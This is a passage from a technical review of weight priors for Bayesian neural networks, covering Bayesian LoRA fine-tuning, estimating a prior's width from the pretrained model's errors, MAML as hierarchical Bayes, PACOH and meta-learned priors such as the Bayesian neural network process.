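Most of the improvement in NLL with BLoB and IVON appears in the single network, before any averaging. Only IVON also improves accuracy, by 1.3 points, though its probabilities are worse than BLoB's. *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON* (Cong, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) had reported a gain of 2.8 points on a model with seven billion weights. But in the 2025 experiments, Cong and colleagues also zeroed the 10% of LoRA parameters with the largest posterior variance after training. They found that this pruning improved calibration and sometimes accuracy, so the 1.3-point gain can't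 be attributed to the prior alone.

*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual pattern. On models with 7 to 30 billion weights, the method cut calibration error by up to 84% and negative log-likelihood by up to 76%, while accuracy stayed competitive.

These tasks may be a poor test of adaptation. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of such methods, the newer Qwen3 models already did well on many of these tasks, and fine-tuning raised accuracy on the harder science questions only from 91.2% to 91.8%. When there is so little to learn, a Bayesian method mostly recalibrates the model. On OpenBookQA, temperature scaling, which only recalibrates, was competitive with BLoB at every model size.

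The Bayesian methods gave better probabilities than single networks when the training set was small, but with more data all the methods gave similar ones. The Bayesian methods also did better in an experiment where the model chose which examples to label next, ten at a time. Laplace-LoRA was the exception, possibly because so few examples give a poor estimate of the curvature. Laplace-LoRA also needed much more memory than the other methods at prediction time. Samplawski and colleagues recommend temperature scaling to anyone who mainly wants a well-calibrated classifier and can collect a validation set.

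All these comparisons test ways of approximating the posterior. They don't vary the centre of the prior, and they provide little evidence about how wide the prior should be.

### Estimating the prior's width from shared errors

Validation and marginal likelihood, the usual ways to choose σ, require a model that has already been fine-tuned. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues instead estimate σ before fine-tuning, from the pretrained model's errors on the training set.

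In a task with two classes, labelled 0 and 1, suppose the pretrained model gives example n a probability pₙ of being in class 1. If the example's label is yₙ, the error is eₙ = yₙ − pₙ. Let gₙ be the gradient of pₙ with respect to the entries of the update z. A small update changes pₙ by about gₙ·z. Under the prior, the entries of z are uncorrelated and have variance θ = Kσ⁴, so the changes for examples n and m have covariance θ gₙ·gₘ.

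Each error is the sum of two parts, the change in probability that the right update would produce and the random noise in the label. The noise is independent from one example to the next, but the update is the same for all of them. For two different examples, therefore,

E[eₙeₘ] ≈ θ gₙ·gₘ

Suppose the pretrained model underestimates the probability that each of two film reviews is positive, and the same change in the weights would raise both probabilities. The errors then have the same sign, and the gradients point in similar directions. Many pairs like this are evidence that the weights need to change a lot. If the signs of the errors are unrelated to the gradients, the errors look like noise and the prior should be narrow.

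Fitting the equation to all pairs by least squares gives

θ̂ = Σ eₙeₘ(gₙ·gₘ) / Σ (gₙ·gₘ)²

where both sums run over pairs of different examples. Take three examples with errors of 0.4, 0.3 and −0.2. If the gradients of the first two have an inner product of 2, those of the first and third −1, and those of the second and third 0, then

θ̂ = (0.12 × 2 + (−0.08) × (−1) + 0) / (4 + 1 + 0) = 0.064

Squared errors of single examples would not work. When the label is 0 or 1, even a model with exactly the right probabilities makes large errors, so one cannot tell from the size of a single error whether the probability was wrong.

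In practice LoRA software multiplies UV by α/K, where α is a constant that the user sets. The variance of an entry becomes θ = α²σ⁴/K, so the prior precision is

1/σ² = α / √(θK)

If the estimate of θ is zero or negative, the method uses the highest precision allowed. The calculation requires one forward and backward pass through the training data, which took at most 40 seconds in these experiments, compared with 30 to 40 minutes for fine-tuning. The calculation uses the target labels, which also enter the likelihood later, but only to set one number.

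Kuśmierczyk and colleagues tested the estimator on synthetic tasks with a known σ. After they excluded tasks where the estimate of θ was not positive, the average estimate of σ was within 4% of the true value for regression and 6% for classification. Estimates for individual tasks varied by 11 to 17%, mainly because each task provides only one update for estimating the variance of all possible updates.

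The formula also assumes small changes. It was accurate when the prior changed the output by a standard deviation of at most about 0.05, but it makes the prior too narrow for larger changes. Fine-tuning can easily exceed that limit. In the next experiment, it raised accuracy on a news task from 70% to 92%, which probably required much larger changes in many of the probabilities.

### Tests on RoBERTa-large

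Kuśmierczyk and colleagues ran a more realistic test with RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, on four datasets: film reviews (SST-2 and MR), customer reviews (CR), and news articles in four categories (AG News). They used 64 to 4,096 labelled examples and held out a fifth of them for validation. They fine-tuned the model without weight decay, then fitted a Laplace approximation with the prior precision from each method. The methods therefore share the same trained network and differ only in the width of the prior. The paper's "MAP predictor" is that network without the Laplace approximation.

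The table gives the test NLL. The last two methods use the validation labels and the others do not.

| Task | Examples | Pretrained model | MAP | Marginal likelihood | Prior predictive matching | MAP, temperature scaling | Validation search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 64 | 0.75 | 1.01 | 1.34 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| CR | 64 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| MR | 64 | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 1.30 | 0.49 |
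| SST-2 | 64 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| AG News | 1,024 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.03 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| CR | 1,024 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| MR | 1,024 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| SST-2 | 1,024 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Prior predictive matching had a lower NLL than the MAP predictor in all 46 runs, at the same accuracy. It beat marginal likelihood in all 35 runs with up to 1,024 examples, but marginal likelihood did better on both film review datasets with 4,096 examples. Validation search was still better on average, by 0.03 to 0.09.

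With 1,024 examples, the MAP predictor with temperature scaling beat the new method on all four tasks. Temperature scaling the new method as well brought it to within about 0.01 of the scaled MAP predictor. So with a few hundred validation labels, the choice of prior makes little difference to the predicted probabilities.

Prior predictive matching is more useful with 64 examples, because only 13 of them are available for validation, and a temperature chosen on 13 labels can be badly wrong, as the results for MR show. The comparison may also understate the method's benefit, because it doesn't need a validation set and could have trained on all 64 examples.

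A posterior can also help detect unfamiliar inputs. The study tested this by mixing news articles with reviews. On the three review tasks, the estimated prior separated the two kinds of text better than validation search in 30 of 34 runs. On the news task, validation search was slightly better.

### Failure at high ranks

According to the formula for the prior precision, one estimate of θ should work at every rank K, with the precision falling in proportion to 1/√K. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues checked this with 1,024 examples and ranks from 4 to 64, choosing the precision with the lowest validation negative log-likelihood as the best.

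| Task | Rank | Best precision | Estimated precision | Test NLL, best | Test NLL, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 2,512 | 3,340 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| AG News | 16 | 631 | 1,670 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AG News | 64 | 158 | 835 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| CR | 4 | 631 | 988 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| CR | 16 | 158 | 494 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| CR | 64 | 63 | 247 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

The best precision fell almost in proportion to 1/K, so at rank 64 the estimated prior was far too narrow. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues trace the mismatch to the linear approximation used for prediction. Let U₀ and V₀ be the trained factors and δU and δV the deviations from them. The product is

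(U₀ + δU)(V₀ + δV) = U₀V₀ + δU V₀ + U₀ δV + δU δV

In the prior, U₀ and V₀ are zero, so only the last term remains, and its variance is proportional to 1/(K × precision²). The linear approximation drops that term and keeps the two middle ones, whose variance is proportional to 1/(K × precision). Holding this variance constant as K changes requires a precision proportional to 1/K. The 1/√K rule is therefore right for the prior but wrong for this approximate posterior. Sampling the factors without linearising the network might reduce the mismatch, but the study didn't try it. Fitting a temperature on validation data removed the loss at every rank.

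### Using the prior during training

The prior had no influence on the trained weights in the main RoBERTa experiments, so those experiments could not show whether it helps the model learn the task. To test this, Kuśmierczyk and colleagues ran a further experiment that added the penalty ‖w‖²/2σ² to the training loss, where w contains the entries of both LoRA factors and σ comes from their estimate. By penalizing large entries in the LoRA factors, this term penalizes moving away from the pretrained weights.

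Calibration improved markedly, but accuracy fell on the smallest training sets and changed little on those with about a thousand examples or more. A good prior should help most when data are scarce, so the drop in accuracy is evidence against the estimated width. The penalty kept the model too close to its pretrained weights, as would be expected if the small-change formula had made the prior too narrow.

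Training with the penalty also made marginal likelihood work better for choosing precisions. The Laplace formula assumes that the trained weights are at the peak of the posterior, which is false for a network trained without a prior. Selecting precisions by marginal likelihood gave values orders of magnitude below the estimate when the network was trained without the penalty, but values close to the estimate, which performed as well, when it was trained with the penalty.

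Samplawski and colleagues also tested LoRA with a weight decay of 0.01. When they added noise to medical images, LoRA stayed confident in its wrong answers both with and without weight decay, while most of the Bayesian methods became less confident. The researchers did not tune the weight decay, so a higher value might have worked better.

Neither study measured whether the penalty also preserves the model's other abilities. L2-SP and elastic weight consolidation both preserved old abilities in smaller networks. A LoRA prior might do the same for a large language model, but it gives every entry of an adapted matrix the same variance, so it can't distinguish a harmless change from one that destroys an old skill. A Fisher penalty could, but estimating it requires examples of the old tasks, and someone who downloads a model often doesn't have its training data.

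*Kalman Bayesian Transformer* (Jing, Wright and colleagues, 2025) applies sequential updating to a transformer that chooses actions. The method freezes most of the network and puts a distribution over the weights of a small final part. Each new sequence of data updates that distribution, so the device running the transformer does not have to store earlier data.

### Pretrained models of atomic forces

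Some pretrained networks outside language, such as interatomic potentials, are small enough for a posterior over all their weights. These networks predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom, which lets chemists simulate how a material moves. The reference energies and forces come from density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical calculation that is too slow to repeat at every step of a long simulation.

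*On-the-Fly Fine-Tuning of Foundational Neural Network Potentials* (Rensmeyer, Kramer and Niggemann, 2025) describes a way to fine-tune pretrained neural network potentials while the simulation runs. The prior is a Gaussian centered on the pretrained weights, as in L2-SP, with a standard deviation of 0.02, 0.2 or 0.5, depending on the network design. Rensmeyer and colleagues considered the learned covariance of Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues impractical because it would have to be built during pretraining.

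The simulation starts with one DFT calculation as the only training example. A sampler draws eight networks from the posterior, and the disagreement between their energy predictions indicates how large the error may be. Whenever the chance that the error exceeds a chosen limit is above 5%, the program runs another DFT calculation, adds the result to the training set and updates the eight networks. There is no validation set to show when training should stop, so the prior has to prevent overfitting.

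For an ethanol molecule, the program triggered 65 DFT calculations, nearly all in the first half of the run. On 150 randomly chosen arrangements from the simulation, the fine-tuned network's typical error was 0.14 kcal/mol, compared with 0.96 for the pretrained network. In a lanthanum manganese oxide crystal, fine-tuning reduced the error from 10.8 to 2.4 kcal/mol, and the model reproduced a change in crystal structure that the pretrained network got wrong. Simulating protons moving through a third material took 31 DFT calculations with a loose error limit and 285 with a strict one.

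The disagreement between the networks was not a reliable error estimate on its own. In the proton simulations, the errors were about twice as large as the disagreement, and the method corrects for this with a factor learned from the DFT results. In the manganese oxide, some errors were large even though the networks agreed. Rensmeyer and colleagues suggest that the prior may be partly responsible, because it draws all eight networks from a small region around the same pretrained weights. They propose trying a function-space prior instead.

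These experiments compare the method with the unmodified pretrained network and with Bayesian networks trained from scratch under an uninformative prior. They do not include ordinary fine-tuning, so the gains combine the effects of the starting point and the prior. The pretraining data also mattered. The method needed fewer accurate examples of stachyose, a large sugar molecule, than training from scratch when the network was pretrained on a less accurate simulation of the same molecule. It needed as many as training from scratch when the pretraining data contained only small molecules. Rensmeyer and colleagues think that atoms in the small molecules had surroundings too different from those in the sugar.

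## Learning a weight prior from many datasets or networks

Estimating how wide the prior should be requires a collection of related tasks, not just a single pretrained network, because the estimate depends on how far the best weights move from one task to the next.

In the one-weight model, the target data alone give an estimate of 2.0 with variance 1. Suppose five source tasks each give an estimate of the same weight, with an error variance of 0.035. Any variation beyond that error must come from differences between tasks, so subtracting 0.035 from the variance of the five estimates gives the prior's variance.

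| Estimates from five source tasks | Learned prior | Estimate for the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1, 1.4, 1.6, 1.9, 2.0 | N(1.6, 0.10) | 1.64 |
| −1.0, 0.4, 1.6, 2.9, 4.1 | N(1.6, 4.0) | 1.92 |

Both priors have the same centre, but the first counts ten times as much as the target data and the second counts a quarter as much. The middle task's estimate is 1.6 in both rows, so someone with only that task could not tell the two situations apart.

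Statisticians call this a hierarchical Bayesian model. Each task j has its own weights w_j, all drawn from one prior with settings ψ, and the modeller chooses the ψ that makes all the datasets together most probable:

p(D₁, …, D_J | ψ) = ∏ⱼ ∫ p(Dⱼ | wⱼ) p(wⱼ | ψ) dwⱼ

Each factor is the evidence for one task. In the one-weight example, the evidence from a single dataset could be highest at a width of zero, but this is much less likely with many tasks. The estimate is still rough with few tasks. If the variation is Gaussian, a variance estimated from five tasks has a standard error of about 70%, and one estimated from 50 tasks has a standard error of about 20%. For a whole network, J tasks can show variation along at most J − 1 directions.

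### MAML as hierarchical Bayes

Meta-learning trains a model on many small tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. The best-known method, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), by Chelsea Finn and colleagues, learns a set of starting weights. For each task, the algorithm takes one or a few gradient steps from these weights on some of the task's examples, then measures the loss on other examples. It adjusts the starting weights to reduce that loss, averaged over tasks.

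MAML contains no explicit prior, but Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, show that the starting weights act as the mean of one. A few gradient steps leave the weights between the starting point and the best fit to the task, as a MAP estimate would. For linear regression the match is exact. If the loss has curvature h, then k steps of size η give the MAP estimate under a Gaussian prior centred on the starting weight, with variance

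[(1 − ηh)⁻ᵏ − 1] / h

With curvature h = 1 and step size η = 0.1, the variance of the implied prior is 0.11 after one gradient step, 0.69 after five and 7.2 after twenty. The user sets the number of steps, and usually their size, so MAML learns the centre of the prior from the tasks but not its width. In a deep network, the match between taking a few steps and using a prior is only approximate, because the steps may not end at the peak of any posterior with a known prior.

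Grant and colleagues used this interpretation to add a Laplace approximation for the uncertainty in each task's weights. With one example of each of five classes from mini-ImageNet, accuracy rose from 48.7% to 49.4%, an increase well within the reported uncertainty of 1.8 points. They used cross-validation to choose the coefficient on the new curvature term, which came out at one millionth, so the term may have contributed little. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 28.9% on this benchmark, so most of the improvement over it came from learning the starting weights.

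*Amortized Bayesian Meta-Learning* (Ravi and Beatson, 2018) learns an explicit prior distribution over the weights, trained so that a few steps of variational inference are enough to reach a good approximate posterior for a new task. The paper reports good uncertainty estimates in few-shot learning and in contextual bandits, where a program must choose actions while still learning what rewards they bring.

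### A prior on the prior

A prior learned from a few tasks can overfit them, just as a network can overfit a few images. Rothfuss, Fortuin and colleagues (2020), in *PACOH*, address this with a hyper-prior, a distribution over possible priors. They use PAC-Bayes theory to bound the expected error on new tasks, then derive the distribution over priors that minimises the bound. With a common choice of constants and m examples per task, the log density it gives to a prior P is, up to a constant,

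log hyper-prior(P) + (1/(m + 1)) Σⱼ log p(Dⱼ | P)

The factor 1/(m + 1) makes a whole task count for about as much as one example. Twenty tasks therefore have roughly the weight of twenty observations against the hyper-prior, whether each task contains ten examples or a thousand. This is reasonable because more examples from the same task reveal nothing about how tasks differ.

For neural networks, the prior P gives each weight an independent Gaussian with a learned mean and standard deviation. The hyper-prior is a zero-centred Gaussian over the means and log standard deviations, so it pulls every weight's prior towards N(0, 1). The algorithm estimates the evidence by drawing networks from P and averaging their likelihoods. It does not need to keep a separate posterior for each training task, unlike an earlier PAC-Bayes method whose memory use grew with the number of tasks.

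Rothfuss and colleagues tested the method on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, using 30 alphabets to learn the prior and 20 to test it. Each task was to tell five characters apart, given five examples of each. Accuracy was 88.5% with the learned prior, 79.5% with a standard Gaussian prior and 69.3% with MAML, although the reported spread for the learned prior was unusually large, at nine points. On calibration data from a Swiss X-ray laser, the learned prior reduced the typical prediction error from 0.53 to 0.37 and the calibration error from 0.085 to 0.027. They report that as few as five tasks can be enough to learn the prior.

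They also compared two Gaussian process methods that learn a prior, one with a hyper-prior and one without. The method without a hyper-prior did much better on the tasks it had learned from than on new ones. This gap was largest with fewer than 100 tasks and disappeared as the number of tasks grew.

### Pooling trained networks

Fitting a distribution to the weights of many separately trained networks gives a distorted spread, because the order of the hidden units is arbitrary. This is also why the average of two networks is a poor centre. If a layer has two units with incoming weights of 3 and −1, and half the training runs put them in the opposite order, each position has a standard deviation of 2 even though every run found the same two units. With 100 units in random order, every position has the same mean and variance. An independent Gaussian for each position then describes only the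 layer's overall spread of weights, much like the distributions that Fortuin and colleagues measured.

MAML largely avoids the problem of units being ordered differently across networks because every task starts from the same weights, and a few gradient steps are unlikely to reorder the units. Another solution is to model parts of the network that do not depend on the order, as Atanov and colleagues did in 2019 with the deep weight prior. They trained convolutional networks on a source dataset and collected the small grids of weights that connect one input channel to one output channel. They then fitted a variational autoencoder to these grids, which let them generate similar ones from random noise. The prior for a new network treats each grid as an independent sample from this autoencoder.

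The deep weight prior improved Bayesian networks when training data were limited, and ordinary convolutional networks trained faster when their starting weights were sampled from it. It can represent edges and other patterns that an independent Gaussian for each weight cannot. But because it draws each grid of convolutional weights independently, it contains no information about which filters should occur together or how later layers should combine them.

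### The Bayesian neural network process

In *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, Rochussen and Fortuin (2026) learn a prior over all the weights of a small network from a collection of datasets. Their Bayesian neural network process (BNNP) develops an idea from *Amortised Inference in Neural Networks for Small-Scale Probabilistic Meta-Learning* (Ashman, Rochussen and Weller, 2023). The BNNP is a neural process, a type of model trained on many datasets to turn a new dataset directly into predictions. Unlike most neural processes, it has an explicit prior that one can inspect or reuse, because its hidden variables are the weights of an ordinary network.

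The method finds the posterior one layer at a time. If the weights of all the earlier layers are known, the last layer is a linear regression on the features they produce, and a Gaussian prior gives an exact Gaussian posterior. The hidden layers have no observed targets, so the BNNP invents them. For each hidden layer, a separate inference network reads each example's input and label, then produces a pseudo-target and a noise variance for every unit in that layer. The posterior for the weights entering a unit is then

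S⁻¹ = Σ⁻¹ + ΦᵀΛΦ

m = S(Σ⁻¹μ + ΦᵀΛy)

Here μ and Σ are the prior's mean and covariance, and m and S are the posterior's. Φ contains the layer's inputs for each example, y contains the pseudo-targets, and Λ is the diagonal matrix of the pseudo-targets' inverse noise variances.

Suppose a unit has one incoming weight with an N(0, 1) prior. Two examples give it inputs of 1 and 2, and the inference network assigns them pseudo-targets of 1 and 3 with noise variances of 1 and 4. The posterior precision is 1 + 1 + 4/4 = 3, and the mean is (1 + 6/4)/3 ≈ 0.83. The algorithm draws a weight from this posterior, computes the unit's outputs, and passes them to the next layer, where the same calculation repeats.

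The BNNP uses the same inference networks for all the datasets, so after training it can compute a posterior for a new dataset in one pass. In a test on synthetic data with a known prior, this posterior was close to the true one. Rochussen and Fortuin suggest that the pseudo-targets help by giving each unit in a layer a definite role, so that only one of the many equivalent orderings of the layer's units applies.

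To train the BNNP, they split each dataset into context examples C, which have labels, and target examples T, which the model must predict. They maximise the average over datasets of

log q(labels of T | inputs of T, C) + ELBO(C)

The first term rewards good predictions. The ELBO is the log evidence for the context labels minus the KL divergence from the approximate posterior to the true one, so it rewards both a prior that makes real datasets probable and an accurate posterior. Either term alone could in principle suffice with a flexible enough model and unlimited data. In practice, training on the ELBO alone tended to leave the prior stuck near the standard Gaussian where it started, and training on predictions alone led to poor priors or numerical failures.

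### What Gaussian weight priors can express

Rochussen and Fortuin first examined which functions such a prior can represent. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 64 units on sawtooth waves, on functions that jump between −1 and 1, and on simulated heartbeats. The priors were Gaussian, with correlations only among weights entering the same unit. Functions drawn from the learned priors looked almost the same as the real ones.

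They also treated each MNIST digit as a function from a pixel's position to its brightness. After training on 60,000 images, a network with four hidden layers of 64 units often produced recognisable digits from weights sampled from its prior. Because the function accepts any position, the same weights can produce the digit on a 100 × 100 grid, although the training images had only 28 × 28 pixels.

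Quality was judged by eye, and at this size it helped to pick a nonlinearity suited to the functions, such as ReLU for sawtooth waves. Still, the experiment shows that the layers can turn Gaussian weights into very structured functions, rather than the vague ones the standard Gaussian prior produces, if the means and covariances are right. The right values are hard to find.

### Better priors and imperfect inference

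Rochussen and Fortuin next tested whether a good prior makes the choice of inference method unimportant. They used the same learned prior with six methods, including SWAG, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and variational inference with an independent Gaussian for each weight. They compared the learned prior with a standard Gaussian prior on three kinds of synthetic function and on rainfall over central Europe, using 16 test datasets for each.

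Each rainfall dataset was a map for one moment between 2010 and 2019. The network predicted rainfall from latitude, longitude and temperature. The test maps had no labelled points in Switzerland, so predictions there relied heavily on the prior. In the samples Rochussen and Fortuin show, the standard prior produces negative rainfall, while the learned prior produces no negative values and leaves large areas dry, as on real maps.

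The learned prior almost always improved predictions, regardless of the inference method. The methods still differed considerably under the learned prior, so a good prior does not remove the need for accurate inference. The rainfall test was favourable to a learned prior because about 7,300 maps were available from the same region and decade, and the training maps included rainfall in Switzerland.

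### Learning only part of the prior

A clinic is unlikely to find thousands of related datasets. Rochussen and Fortuin tested priors learned from very few. One task was to predict the age of abalone, a shellfish, as estimated from the rings in its shell. They learned a prior from one dataset of males and one of females, then tested it on infants. The other task was to predict how far mouse bone-marrow cells had developed. For this, they learned a prior from ten groups of 9 to 373 cells each and tested it on another group.

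The prior has far more settings than the network has weights. A unit with 64 incoming weights needs 64 means and 2,080 variances and covariances, so the abalone prior has more than a quarter of a million settings to learn from two datasets. Rochussen and Fortuin therefore fixed the prior of the later weights at the standard Gaussian and learned the rest. This serves a similar purpose to the hyper-prior in PACOH, but more crudely, since each weight's prior is either unconstrained or fixed.

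Learning 80% of the prior worked best for abalone, and learning 50% worked best for the cells. These partly learned priors beat the fully learned prior, which clearly overfitted on abalone, and the other neural processes. But each problem had only one test dataset, and the best fraction was chosen by comparing results on that same dataset. Someone with two source datasets would still need a way to choose the fraction in advance.

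### Linearised networks and mixtures of priors

Park, Almecija and colleagues (2026), in *Tractable Uncertainty-Aware Meta-Learning*, published a different solution at about the same time, developed from a 2022 workshop paper. They replace the network with its linear approximation around learned weights θ₀:

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + J(x)(θ − θ₀)

J(x) contains the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. With a Gaussian prior on θ − θ₀ and Gaussian noise, the posterior and the evidence can be computed exactly, so no inference network is needed. The prior's covariance lets the weights vary only along the leading directions of the Fisher information matrix, and training sets the variance along each.

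When the tasks fall into groups, such as sine waves and straight lines, Park and colleagues use a mixture of Gaussian priors, one for each group, without needing group labels. For a new task, the method picks the prior under which the task's examples have the highest evidence. With five examples from a sine wave or a line, its mean squared error was 0.002, compared with 0.53 for MAML and 0.13 for the best neural process. On the harder task of judging an object's orientation from images, the method had the lowest error of those compared when given five examples per object. With ten, a method that combines learned features with a Gaussian process did better (3.9 degrees against 7.7).

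Rochussen and Fortuin argue that their results make a mixture unnecessary, because a single Gaussian over the weights could produce several kinds of digit. The two findings are compatible, because a single Gaussian can produce separate groups of functions only if the network is nonlinear in its weights. A linearised network's output is a linear function of its weights, so a Gaussian over them always gives a Gaussian process over functions, which cannot form separate groups. Linearising also fixes the features during adaptation, which critics see as a limitation of infinitely wide networks. The linearised method so far handles only regression.

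The exact evidence can also help detect a prior that doesn't fit the task. In the one-weight example, the misleading prior N(−1, 0.25) gave a small posterior variance, with no sign that anything was wrong. But it predicts an observation near −1 with a standard deviation of 1.12, so the observed 2.0 is 2.7 standard deviations away. Park and colleagues use the evidence this way to detect tasks unlike those in training. After learning from sine waves and lines, their method separated quadratic curves from familiar tasks with an AUROC of 0.994 from five examples. The neural processes scored about 0.5, no better than chance.

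### Network size and the single dataset

These methods have mostly worked with small networks. The largest BNNP in the experiments had four hidden layers of 96 units, or about 37,000 weights, compared with 23 million in the residual networks of the transfer-learning studies. The time needed to compute the posterior for a layer grows with the cube of its number of inputs and linearly with its number of units, so widening every layer from 64 to 1,000 units would make the computation take about 60,000 times as long. Learning a prior over a small set of added parameters may be more practical for large models. *Amortized Bayesian Meta-Learning for Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Snell and Griffiths, 2025) applies the approach of Ravi and Beatson to LoRA.

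The need for several related datasets is harder to avoid. Rochussen and Fortuin describe finding a good prior from a single dataset as an unsolved problem. In *Last Layer Empirical Bayes*, Villecroze, Wang and Loaiza-Ganem (2025) tried to learn a prior from one dataset, but only for the last layer. They represented the prior with a normalising flow, which passes Gaussian noise through an invertible network to produce a more flexible distribution.

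Their analysis explains why one dataset is of so little use for learning a prior. The prior appears in the ELBO only through the KL divergence, so a fully flexible prior can match the approximate posterior and reduce that term to zero. The ELBO then depends only on the fit to the labels, which is best when the posterior, and therefore the prior, puts all its probability on the best-fitting weights. In the one-weight example, the evidence is highest for a prior with all its probability at 2.0, which adds no information beyond the data.

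A network usually has many best-fitting weight vectors, so its learned prior can keep some spread. Villecroze and colleagues rely on the flow's invertibility to stop the prior collapsing to a point. When they used a non-invertible network instead, the prior did collapse. On CIFAR-10, their method was 92.9% accurate and the ordinary network was 92.8% accurate. Their method also detected photographs of house numbers as well as a last-layer Laplace approximation did. Across four image datasets, it performed about as well as methods that needed similar amounts of computation, but not consistently better. An ensemble of five ordinary networks reached 94.8% on CIFAR-10 but required training all five.
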